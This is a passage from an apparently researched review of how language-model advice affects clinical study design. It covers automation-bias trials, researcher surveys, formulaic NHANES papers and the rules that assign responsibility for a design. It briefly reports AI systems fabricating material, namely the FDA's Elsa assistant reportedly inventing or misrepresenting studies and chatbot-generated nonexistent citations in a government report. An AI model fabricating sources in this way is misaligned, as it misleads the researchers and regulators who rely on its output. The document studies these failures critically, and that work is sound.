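Researchers can measure overreliance more directly by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

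| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The inexperienced ones were right about 20% of the time, which happens to be the share of errors the novice caught in the earlier invented example of when advice reduces errors.

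The suggestions were simulated, and a category on a scale is very different from a chatbot's explanation. The comparison also can't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made without a suggestion. They may have found some of those mammograms difficult.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial closer to everyday chatbot use, in which physicians with AI training are free to ignore the model. One group gets ChatGPT-4o's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other gets advice without errors. This design has a similar weakness, because the group with flawed advice also misses out on correct advice in those cases, so a lower score could reflect lost help as well as damage from the errors.

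*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. The comparison with unaided performance makes this stronger evidence of harm.

The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. A chatbot that gives a good reason for every design choice may therefore be more persuasive without being easier to check.

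*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also suggests that expertise makes people less susceptible to a model's influence. It tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases, and the more advanced residents were much less susceptible (odds ratio 0.09). With so few residents, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

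In these studies, experience helped when it was with the task itself. A cardiologist with 20 years of practice may be good at spotting a wrong diagnosis of heart failure but could still be a beginner at choosing time zero. On study design questions, that cardiologist is probably more like the inexperienced radiologists.

### From diagnosis to study design

One trial set a task closer to planning a study, though its subject was marketing. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) gave 1,053 first-year students 45 minutes to recommend ways to promote their university's merchandise shop. They randomly assigned whole classes to training in causal reasoning, access to GPT-4o, both or neither. The training taught students to explain why a cause should have its effect and to say what would prove them wrong.

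Access to GPT-4o raised the score for students' recommendations by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 with neither the model nor training. Access alone did not lead students to explain mechanisms or say what would prove them wrong. Training led them to do both but didn't raise their scores, partly because the graders preferred conventional answers. Students who had both the training and GPT-4o kept using what they had learned.

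The study included only 13 classes, several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, and nobody planted errors in the model's answers. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a protocol by how well it reads. A model can help a student produce a recommendation that graders like without prompting the student to ask how the recommendation could be wrong. Researchers most need to ask that question when they draw a causal diagram or choose a comparison group.

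The evidence on overreliance described here comes from diagnosis. The problem could be smaller in study design, because the physicians had only minutes for each case, while a researcher usually has weeks and can consult colleagues or a methodologist. It could also be larger, because most physicians know far more about diagnosis than about epidemiology, and checking an analysis can mean reading its code line by line, which a novice can't do.

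The most important difference is whether the user ever finds out about the mistake. If a physician accepts a model's suggestion of a simple chest infection and the patient has a clot in the lung, the patient may get worse, return to hospital or have a scan that reveals the error. Some patients recover despite the wrong diagnosis and others go to a different doctor, but what happens to the patient often gives the physician a reason to reconsider.

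A study with the wrong time zero comes with no such warning. The error may be discovered only if somebody re-analyses the data or runs a trial, as happened with hormone therapy, and for many questions nobody will do either. Even when a later study gets a different result, the researcher can attribute it to differences in patients or doses.

Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to establish their system's credibility. In study design, reliance on a model could grow even when its advice is bad, because a clinician who gets a flawed study published may count the advice as a success and use the model again for the next study.

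## Surveys, published papers and reported cases

Three surveys provide some evidence of how many researchers ask models for advice and what they ask, which experiments on how people respond to that advice do not show. *Role of large language models in mental health research* (Linardon, Messer and colleagues, 2025) covers mental health researchers in 42 countries. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action* (Smith, Girin and colleagues, 2026) covers trainees in the field epidemiology programmes of Canada, the United States and Europe, who investigate outbreaks for public-health agencies. *Integrating large language models in biostatistical workflows for clinical and translational research* (Grambow, Desai and colleagues, 2025) covers biostatisticians at Duke and Stanford universities.

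| | Mental health researchers | Field epidemiology trainees | Biostatisticians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | March–April 2025 | November–December 2024 | September–October 2024 |
| Respondents | 714 of about 4,000 | 105 of 220 | 69 of 208 |
| Use AI in their work | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| Writing | Proofreading: 69% | Drafting text: 29% | Editing: 76% |
| Code | Writing or refining code: 50% | Fixing code: 91% | Writing, fixing or documenting code: 78% |
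| Closest to design | Study design or methodology: 15% | Suggesting analytic methods: 28% | Learning new techniques or software: 53% |

The last three rows are percentages of users. For the biostatisticians, they cover only those who used models for that general kind of work.

Researchers mostly use models for writing and code. Only 76 of the 714 mental health researchers, about 11%, had asked a model for help with study design or methodology, and 88 had asked for help interpreting results. Four of the 69 trainees who used AI had asked it for study questions.

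These figures probably understate how often models influence design, because code contains design decisions. If a clinician asks for "code for a survival analysis" without specifying a start date and adjustment variables, the model's code will set them. In the eye study, the agent's code wrongly excluded 184 eyes, but a survey would have counted the agent's work as help with coding.

*Safety and Analgesic Consumption Impact of Continuous Peripheral Regional Analgesia* (October 2026) is an observational study of people with crush injuries from an earthquake. The researchers declare that they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5 to clean and link four sources of hospital data, write and run the analysis code, find literature and draft the text. They say they checked everything and interpreted the findings themselves. There is no sign that anything went wrong, but linking records and deriving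 variables can determine who is in a study and what counts as exposure.

### Who answers surveys, and how quickly they go out of date

People who use language models may be more willing to answer a survey about them. If none of the biostatisticians who didn't respond used a model, the share of users at Duke and Stanford would be 21%, not 64%. *Key takeaways from Stanford’s symposium on AI for Data Science* mentions a poll of the Stanford unit in which fewer than 15% used AI in their work, though that poll may predate the survey.

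However, use has grown since these surveys. *Current status of medical students' use of large language models* reports that the share of students who used a model for their graduation thesis rose from 27% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey, *Physician AI sentiment report*, found that nearly 40% of physicians use AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024, though this figure does not measure use in planning studies.

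Of the 41 biostatisticians who answered a question about errors, 29 had received a wrong answer that could have had significant consequences if they had missed it. One reported that a model had swapped exposure and outcome when interpreting an odds ratio. The biostatisticians caught such errors mainly by knowing the subject, checking other sources, testing code and reading the output carefully. A researcher with less statistical training can do some of this, but may not recognise a swapped exposure and outcome. The survey also could not capture errors that nobody noticed.

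ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health*, which draws on a 2025 survey of US state and territorial health agencies, reports that 55% of agencies named a lack of skills or knowledge as a barrier to using AI. NACCHO, the association of county and city health departments, reports that 93% of local departments surveyed in Ohio did not allow AI tools to be used with sensitive data, and that a third had no clear person in charge of decisions about AI. Staff in departments with this ban could still ask a chatbot how to design a study, since that requires no patient data.

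### What health professionals and researchers worry about

*Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) is an overview of 42 systematic reviews. The most common concerns in the reviews were about what the models can do, including biased or outdated training data and invented references. Ethical, legal and social concerns came next, followed by costs.

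The overview is better evidence of people's concerns than of actual problems. Yarar and colleagues rated the quality of 40 of the reviews as critically low and the other two as low. Only six reviews had assessed the risk of bias in their sources, and poor reporting made it impossible to calculate how many sources the reviews shared. This means a concern could appear in many reviews because they cite the same few studies. Most of the reviews date from 2023 and 2024. None of the overview's themes is specifically about study design.

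### 341 papers from one health survey

If AI tools are changing how people do research, the effects might be visible in published papers. The best-known evidence concerns NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data, which are cross-sectional and cover hundreds of variables.

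Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched two databases for papers with "NHANES" in the title, along with "association" or "correlation" and "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept the 341 papers that reported a significant association between a single predictor and a health condition, excluding studies of several factors together.

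| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020 | 25 (about 4 a year) |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 1 January to 9 October 2024 | 190 |

The 2021 figure is calculated from the paper's other totals. The last row covers just over nine months, so the full-year count would have been higher.

Many of the papers followed the same template, with one predictor, one condition and an odds ratio. Suchak and colleagues object that conditions such as depression have many causes, and treat a single-factor design as a warning sign. But the papers typically adjusted for variables such as age, sex, smoking and education, and a randomised trial of one drug is also a single-factor study. Putting every predictor into one model would invite the common mistake of reading each coefficient as an effect. The more serious problem is that a paper can follow the template without giving any reason to suspect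 the predictor or choose those adjustments.

The researchers also found that many papers used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on an index of inflammation, ten left out survey years that had data on the condition they studied. Two of them examined diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available from 1999 to 2020. An analyst could choose the years that give a significant result. The reason for leaving out years may be innocent, such as a confounder that the survey measured only in certain years, but a paper should state the reason.

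### What happened after correction for multiple testing

Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant association with a different predictor or, in the case of physical activity, the same one twice. A correction for multiple testing raises the p-values to allow for the chance findings that come from running many tests. Suchak and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest and calculates:

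adjusted p = p × 28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) / rank ≈ 110 × p / rank

For example, a study of muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th. Its adjusted value was 110 × 0.008 / 15 = 0.059, just above the threshold. Only 13 of the 28 findings remained significant.

That number depends heavily on the method. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the sum in brackets, and all 28 findings would have survived it, because even the largest p-value on the list (0.044) is below 0.05. But the list contains only published successes. If researchers tested hundreds of predictors and published the ones that worked, even the stricter method is too lenient. The result therefore doesn't mean that 13 of the findings are true and 15 are false.

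Such corrections do not remove confounding. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, describe three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. A fourth NHANES study found that the association disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and reliable access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the more careful one had two. A clinician who asks a model to summarise this literature could easily get the answer that most of these papers gave.

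### The same study, published again

Maupin and colleagues also looked for NHANES papers that examined the same exposure and outcome in the same population, ignoring small differences such as survey years or age limits. They searched for a list of popular exposures and outcomes in papers from January 2021 to July 2025. Of the 3,465 papers that matched the list, 411 (12%) belonged to a set of near-duplicates. Three pairings of exposure and outcome had six papers each. One paired the oxidative balance score, a score for diet and lifestyle, with chronic kidney disease, and its six papers all appeared within a year.

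The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. The researchers say the only plausible explanation they see for the surge is hidden common authorship, in which a business known as a paper mill produces similar papers and sells them to different customers.

Coincidence may explain more of the duplication than they allow. If 100 teams each pick one of 1,000 fashionable topics at random, there are 4,950 pairs of teams, and about five of those pairs will pick the same topic. With 200 teams, there are 19,900 pairs and about 20 matches, so doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the chance duplicates. That is well short of the 17-fold increase that Maupin and colleagues report, but formulaic papers increased much faster than NHANES papers in general. Suchak and colleagues' count rose almost sixfold between 2022 and October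 2024, and a sixfold rise would multiply chance matches by about 36. Many of the duplicates were also submitted at nearly the same time, so separate teams might not have known about each other.

Editors missed duplicates they could have found by searching for the title. In 67 cases, the same journal published the same pairing more than once.

### Nine datasets with unusual growth

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the search to 36 health datasets. They used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the following three years and flagged a dataset if its 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval. They then checked whether titles had become more alike and whether authors' countries had changed.

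Nine datasets showed what the researchers consider hallmarks of exploitation by paper mills. They include NHANES, UK Biobank, the FDA's database of suspected drug side effects (FAERS) and MIMIC, the hospital database used in several tests of agents. The number of papers using the nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast.

Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US source of death statistics and other health data, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years. The number of papers on that dataset with a last-named author in Pakistan rose from 1 to 553. Across all nine datasets, the share of papers from China rose from 27% to 45%.

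The evidence is weaker for UK Biobank. No word's share of its titles rose by more than four percentage points, and Spick and colleagues acknowledge that the biobank has released a lot of new data. They did not review the papers individually, so the figure of 11,577 is an estimate of how many papers were unexpected, not how many were bad.

### Did language models cause the growth?

Reyer Zwiggelaar, a member of Suchak's team, describes "a troubling surge in AI-assisted papers" in Aberystwyth University's *AI fuels surge in questionable health research, study warns* (2025). But none of the three studies measured whether authors had used AI. The attribution to AI is based on timing, formulaic titles and changes in where authors work.

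The timing does not clearly support the idea that language models caused the growth. Suchak and colleagues' count roughly tripled in 2021 and tripled again in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, too late to help with most papers published that year. The count rose 2.5-fold in 2023 and, if papers kept appearing at the same pace after 9 October, tripled again in 2024. The early numbers are small, and growth might have slowed without language models, but it did not obviously speed up when they arrived. Spick and colleagues' forecast has a related weakness. It extends past increases, so it would be too low for any dataset whose output was already multiplying.

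Researchers can write formulaic titles without a language model by copying a template, and naming the dataset and design in the title is good practice. Suchak and colleagues selected papers by the words in their titles, so a change in how researchers write titles would raise their count even if the research stayed the same. They also use "AI" broadly. Their examples of automation include ordinary software packages that download NHANES data, and some of these packages existed years before ChatGPT.

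Both teams acknowledge that career incentives could explain the change in authors' countries. Language models may also have contributed in a less worrying way, by helping people write in English, which some of the trainees in Smith and colleagues' survey valued. A tool that only corrected grammar could increase publications from China and Pakistan without influencing any design decisions.

Paper mills are another possible cause, with or without AI. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, points out that respected public data give a paper instant credibility, and that a group can correlate variables until it finds a significant result. But Suchak and colleagues do not attribute any individual paper to a mill, and Spick and colleagues say they can't distinguish a mill from many individuals using language models from the outside.

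Open data made all of this easier but can't be the whole explanation. Researchers must apply or obtain credentials to use MIMIC and CHARLS (a Chinese study of ageing), and TriNetX requires an institutional licence, yet all three are among the nine. Meanwhile, publications using the Cancer Genome Atlas, which has open tools for downloading data, fell by about 20%.

Language models probably made these papers easier to write and code, especially from 2023, but nobody has shown how much of the growth the models caused. Maupin and colleagues showed that models can help produce such papers. They had models rewrite three published papers, and the results stayed below the usual warning levels of a leading plagiarism checker, though the researchers still needed about two hours per paper to correct errors.

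The papers could also affect the advice that models give. A model trained on thousands of NHANES papers that follow the same template may suggest that template to a clinician who asks for a study idea.

### How journals responded

*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) reports that similar manuscripts had begun to overwhelm some journals. Suchak and colleagues recommend that editors reject more formulaic papers without peer review, and they supply a model rejection letter. They also recommend that journals appoint statistical reviewers and that data providers issue auditable account numbers. In July 2025, the *Journal of Global Health* published reporting guidelines for such studies, *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*.

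Maupin and colleagues cite September 2025 policy announcements from two larger publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, and a *BMJ* news report that some journals were automatically rejecting papers based on public health datasets. They warn that such measures may have moved poor papers to other journals or datasets instead of reducing their number.

Automatic rejection would also exclude sound work. The study that corrected the vitamin D finding used NHANES, so a ban on papers using that dataset would have blocked the correction and left the three earlier papers in print. If journals had refused every 2025 paper based on the nine datasets, they would have rejected about 11,400 papers expected from the earlier trend, nearly as many as the unexpected ones. Such a ban would most affect researchers who lack the money or contacts to collect their own data.

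It would be fairer to reject a paper because it gives no reason for its hypothesis or its choice of survey years, but an editor has to read the paper to find that out. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) gives similar advice to systematic reviewers, listing formulaic titles, a lack of preregistration, implausible effects and uncorrected multiple testing as reasons for closer scrutiny.

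### Invented citations in government work

In May 2025, the US "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission, chaired by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the report's cited sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told NOTUS that she had not written a paper on adolescent anxiety that the report listed under her name. *The Washington Post* then reported that some references contained a marker associated with OpenAI's software, which is strong evidence that someone had used the software to find or format sources.

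The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". The health department corrected the references and said that the substance of the report had not changed. But a missing study is more than a formatting problem, because the claim it was cited for lacks that evidence.

In July 2025, CNN reported that employees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had seen the agency's AI assistant, Elsa, invent studies or misrepresent real ones. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. The employees' accounts are a reason for concern, but they don't show how often Elsa made such errors or whether any affected a decision about a drug.

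Neither case was about study design, where an error such as a wrong time zero is much harder to spot than an invented citation. Invented citations are unusually easy to expose because a reporter with no medical training can search for a title and find that the paper doesn't exist.

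## Who answers for a design that a model proposed

Many people have a chance to stop a flawed study design before it affects patients. Suppose a physician asks a chatbot how to test whether a drug taken after hospital discharge prevents deaths. The chatbot suggests starting follow-up at discharge and labelling everyone who ever took the drug as treated. As in the earlier example, that choice can make a useless drug appear to save lives. A supervisor approves the plan, an ethics committee clears it, a journal publishes the result and a guideline panel recommends the drug.

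### The author and the supervisor

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to contribute substantially to the study, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. A chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, so humans are responsible for whatever it helped produce. The physician is therefore responsible for the choice of time zero, even though a chatbot made it.

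This accountability only requires authors to make sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about the work, which the physician can do without having been able to spot the mistake. ICMJE also tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong, but does not explain what an author who can't judge the output should do.

Under ICMJE's rules, a supervisor is accountable for the work only if listed as an author, not just named in the acknowledgements. General supervision alone doesn't make someone an author. A supervisor listed as an author is as accountable as the physician, and should also have confidence in the integrity of the co-authors' contributions.

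ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and, in some circumstances, count as misconduct. An honest design error usually leads to a correction or a retraction, and US federal rules exclude honest error from research misconduct. The physician could therefore face more serious consequences for failing to disclose the chatbot than for following its bad advice.

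It is also unclear whether the physician has to disclose the advice. ICMJE wants authors to disclose AI use in the production of the submitted work. Its examples place help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Design isn't among the examples, so authors could reasonably disagree about whether the general rule covers it. A paper might therefore never mention that a chatbot proposed the eligibility criteria and time zero, even though the same contribution from a colleague would count towards authorship.

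The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research come closer to covering design. In the April 2025 version, the Commission holds researchers responsible for their results and asks them to name the tools they used "substantially". Basic help with writing doesn't count as substantial use, but formulating research aims or developing hypotheses may. Choosing time zero would be a similar use. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a physician outside a European research project may never have heard of them.

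### The funder and the ethics committee

A grant application includes a research plan, so a funder may see the design before the study begins. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. These rules address originality and the number of applications, not whether the design is sound. They would probably not affect a physician who wrote the plan and asked a chatbot only about follow-up. Many studies of hospital records also have no grant.

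An ethics committee looks mainly at risks to participants. US committees must check that researchers minimise those risks through sound research design, so they have a reason to question a bad plan. But the main risk to patients in a study of existing records is a loss of privacy, which a wrong time zero does not increase. US regulations also exempt much research on existing records from full review. Analysing public data without names, such as the NHANES files, generally doesn't count as research on human subjects. Many of the formulaic NHANES papers may therefore have reached a journal without any ethics committee examining their design.

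None of the rules described in this section requires an ethics committee to ask whether a model proposed the design. Some committees may have added the question to their forms, but it is unclear how many. The answer would help only if a member of the committee could tell a good design from a bad one, and that member could judge the design by reading the protocol.

### The journal

ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors whether and how they used AI, and warns that some may not admit it. Roy Perlis and colleagues found that the share of papers submitted to journals that disclosed AI use rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over the period they studied. Perlis believes that authors underreport it. The surveys of researchers suggest the same, since they show much higher rates of AI use, although someone who uses AI at work doesn't necessarily use it for every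 paper. Of the disclosed uses, 67.7% involved improving the language and 7.3% developing statistical models.

Some journals have gone further than ICMJE. *2026 Lancet AI Guidelines*, a summary by Editage, a company that sells editing services, describes rules that treat AI use in research separately from its use in writing. Authors have to describe AI use in the research in the methods section, keep their prompts and supply them where applicable. *Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, from the Colombian journal *Prospectiva*, states that AI tools can't be accountable for published work or research design. Under that rule, authors can't hold the tool responsible for a design error, but the rule doesn't help editors find the error.

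Disclosing a model's involvement is less useful for design than for text or code. The starting date for follow-up should be in the methods section whoever chose it, and a competent reviewer can judge it there. A reviewer who doesn't recognise immortal time bias won't be helped by knowing that ChatGPT was used. Disclosure could be more useful later, if researchers discovered that a particular model often recommended the wrong starting date. A record of the model version and the prompts would then help them find the affected studies.

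### The guideline panel and the regulators

The guideline panel may be the last group able to catch the flaw before it affects patients. Its members answer for their recommendation, but they usually work from the published paper and won't know about the chatbot unless the authors disclosed it.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, has rules that cover design more directly. NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (August 2024) requires companies and other organisations that submit evidence to declare their use of AI, explain why they chose the method and describe the human input. They remain accountable for everything they submit.

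NICE considers the use of AI to estimate a treatment's effect "potentially very influential and therefore higher-risk". It expects submitters to add sensitivity analyses, compare the results with those of other suitable methods, and present the results alongside existing clinical evidence. NICE also includes defining inclusion and exclusion criteria among the uses of AI in trial design. It wants full details of any AI approach used in a trial, such as a model that selects the cohort.

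However, much of the statement concerns machine-learning methods that analyse data. A company that took a chatbot's suggestion about follow-up and carried it out with ordinary regression might argue that the suggestion wasn't an AI method for estimating an effect. NICE could fairly reply that the requirement to declare AI use is general. A company that cites the physician's paper in its submission has a better excuse, since it may not know that a chatbot was involved. NICE is now developing a best-practice framework that it can keep updating, and plans for its new guidance to replace the 2024 statement.

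The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the framework's seven steps for establishing that a model is credible. The company:

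1. defines the question it wants to answer;
2. defines the context of use, meaning what the model will do and how people will use its output;
3. assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be;
4. writes a plan for testing whether the model is credible in that role;
5. carries out the plan;
6. documents the results and any departures from the plan;
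7. decides whether the model is good enough for the role.

If a company sought approval for the discharge drug with a design that only a chatbot had checked, the chatbot's influence would be high and a wrong decision could have serious consequences. The company would then need to test the chatbot rigorously, for example by asking it to design studies for which experts already know the right time zero. Few clinicians test a chatbot this way before taking its advice.

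But the FDA may not have meant to include design advice. A protocol is not evidence about a drug, so a company could argue that the chatbot produced no information to support the decision. However, Hogan Lovells' *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use* notes that the draft exempts AI used for operational efficiency only when it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Choosing the wrong time zero affects reliability, so the argument for including design advice seems stronger.

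None of this is binding yet. The FDA labels the draft "Not for implementation", and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as still awaiting a final version in mid-2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and head of AI have made the agency's next steps uncertain. In November 2026, the FDA, which now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, still described a regulatory framework for it as a priority (FDA, 2026).

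The European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote its *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) for regulators' own staff, such as an official who uses a chatbot to assess a physician's study. The EMA tells staff to review all output, check more carefully when more is at stake, and test code even if it runs without an error.

Most of this would be good advice for researchers too. Asking the model to confirm its own answer is weaker advice because, as with GPT-4o's sample size calculations, it mainly helps users who know which step to question.

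The two agencies also published ten joint principles on 14 January 2026. They include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*. Mondaq's *EMA and FDA align on good AI practice in drug development* suggests that the principles could apply to AI-assisted trial design and the analysis of patient records. EMA describes them as broad guidance on generating evidence, from early research to safety monitoring, for companies that develop medicines or apply to sell them. An academic physician with no connection to a drug application is outside that intended audience. The EU is still developing more detailed guidelines.

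### The developer and the EU's research exclusion

The company that built the chatbot is in the best position to test and correct it, but it has few duties towards anyone affected by the study. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, is the obvious place to look for such duties. To protect scientific freedom, it excludes AI systems and models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. ChatGPT was not built solely for that purpose, so the exclusion may not cover a physician who uses it for research.

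The Act's research exclusion almost certainly doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. It depends on why the developer built the system and put it into service, not on how a particular user uses it, and companies offer these chatbots for homework, programming and thousands of other tasks besides research. The Act's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, confirm that AI systems not built solely for research remain subject to the Act when people use them in research.

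A university that builds a study design assistant only for scientists would have a much better claim to the exclusion. The law may therefore exempt a specialised research tool but cover the general chatbot that a physician uses instead.

Being covered by the Act makes little difference here. Its strictest requirements apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, that does not include advice on observational studies. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) likewise concludes that most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines will not face these requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess large-scale risks. Neither duty requires a developer to test whether its chatbot chooses the right time zero.

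A patient harmed by the guideline could try to sue the chatbot's developer. New EU rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But the patient would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that its advice caused the harm, even though the physician, the journal and the guideline panel had all accepted the result.

### Which rules reach the design

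| Rule and date | Who should follow it | Does it cover a design that a model proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE recommendations, January 2026 | Authors and editors | Authors answer for the design, but the disclosure examples omit it |
| European Commission living guidelines, April 2025 | Researchers, universities and funders | Yes, if the use is substantial, but they are voluntary |
| US National Institutes of Health notice, July 2025 | Grant applicants | Yes, but only to protect originality |
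| NICE position, August 2024 | Organisations submitting evidence | Yes, once the study is part of a submission |
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Drug companies and other sponsors | Probably, if it affects the reliability of results, but it is not in force |
| EMA language model principles, August 2024 | Regulators' staff | No |
| Joint EMA and FDA principles, January 2026 | Companies developing medicines | Only in general terms |
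| EU AI Act, in force since 2024 | Mainly developers and organisations using AI | No specific duty |

### Is the author's responsibility enough?

Most of these rules leave responsibility with the people who carry out or submit the research. ICMJE and Perlis defend this for journals, and Perlis argues that disclosing AI use at least makes authors think briefly about their responsibility. Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023) take a similar position in *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, on behalf of nine editors of bioethics and humanities journals. They hold that AI tools should not be authors and that humans keep final responsibility for a paper.

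A clear rule that authors are responsible for the design lets readers know whom to contact and keeps authors from escaping criticism by blaming a chatbot. If authors could pass some of the blame to the developer, they might check the chatbot's advice less carefully. The physician also had other options, such as consulting a methodologist or dropping the study.

Critics of human oversight argue that it means little to hold people responsible for something they can't control or judge. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails. Elish's examples included pilots and nuclear plant operators. The comparison with the physician is imperfect, because the physician had months to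 consult an expert and a pilot can't leave a failing aircraft to do so.

An objection from the legal and technology scholar Ben Green fits study design better. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on government algorithms, Green concluded that people often can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and that a nominal human check can make a poor tool seem acceptable. Green wants institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Neither Elish nor Green was writing about clinical research, but Wu, Fu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the eye study, arguing that novices can't check an agent's code.

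The published record also supports the critics. The timing problems that Yaacoub and colleagues found were in papers that predate ChatGPT and whose human authors could be held to account. The finding doesn't show how many more errors there would have been without that accountability, but it gives reason to doubt that accountability alone is enough.

When a chatbot designs a study, the physician who signs the paper is responsible for the design but may be unable to explain why follow-up starts at discharge, and has no colleague to ask. Defenders can reply that authors have always signed papers containing work they couldn't check. A cardiologist may not understand a statistician's model, and the statistician may know little about the heart. The ICMJE accepts this, but expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts of the work. This is a good reply when a statistician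 designed the study, because the physician can ask the statistician to explain it.

The disagreement is partly about what responsibility is for. The current rules settle who must respond when someone finds an error. They are much less convincing as a way to prevent errors, because they don't require the responsible person to be competent. NICE comes closest to requiring competence when it calls for "a capable and informed human in the loop", but it doesn't say how a submitter should prove that the human is capable.

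Journals could add that requirement without waiting for new laws. An editor could ask which author chose time zero and the adjustment variables, and why. The question would apply whether the idea came from a chatbot, a textbook or an earlier paper, so it wouldn't depend on honest disclosure of AI use. It would be hardest on researchers without a methodologist to consult, many of them in poorer countries, and journals or universities would need to offer help to avoid excluding them. An editor who asks in writing may also receive a fluent answer that a chatbot wrote.

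## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Safeguards can do more good while the physician is still choosing the design or checking the analysis than after the study is finished, when a journal editor might ask why follow-up starts at discharge. Some of these early safeguards have impressive test results, but most of the tests measured how faithfully an agent followed a protocol someone else had written.

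### Protocol templates

A template makes it harder to skip a design decision. In *HARmonized Protocol Template to Enhance Reproducibility of hypothesis evaluating real‐world evidence studies*, Wang, Pottegård and colleagues (2022) introduced HARPER, a template for studies that estimate a treatment's effect from routine health data. It has separate tables for time zero, inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria, exposure, outcome, follow-up and the variables to adjust for. In each table, the user enters what the study measures, when, in which care setting and with what kind of code, and explains why. Other tables cover the main analysis and the sensitivity analyses. The user also draws a diagram of the study's timing and records the date and reason for every later change to the protocol.

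The physician studying the drug taken after discharge would have to enter the discharge date as time zero and an exposure period that runs for months after it. A reviewer could quickly spot the conflict, but a physician who has never heard of immortal time could fill in both tables without noticing it.

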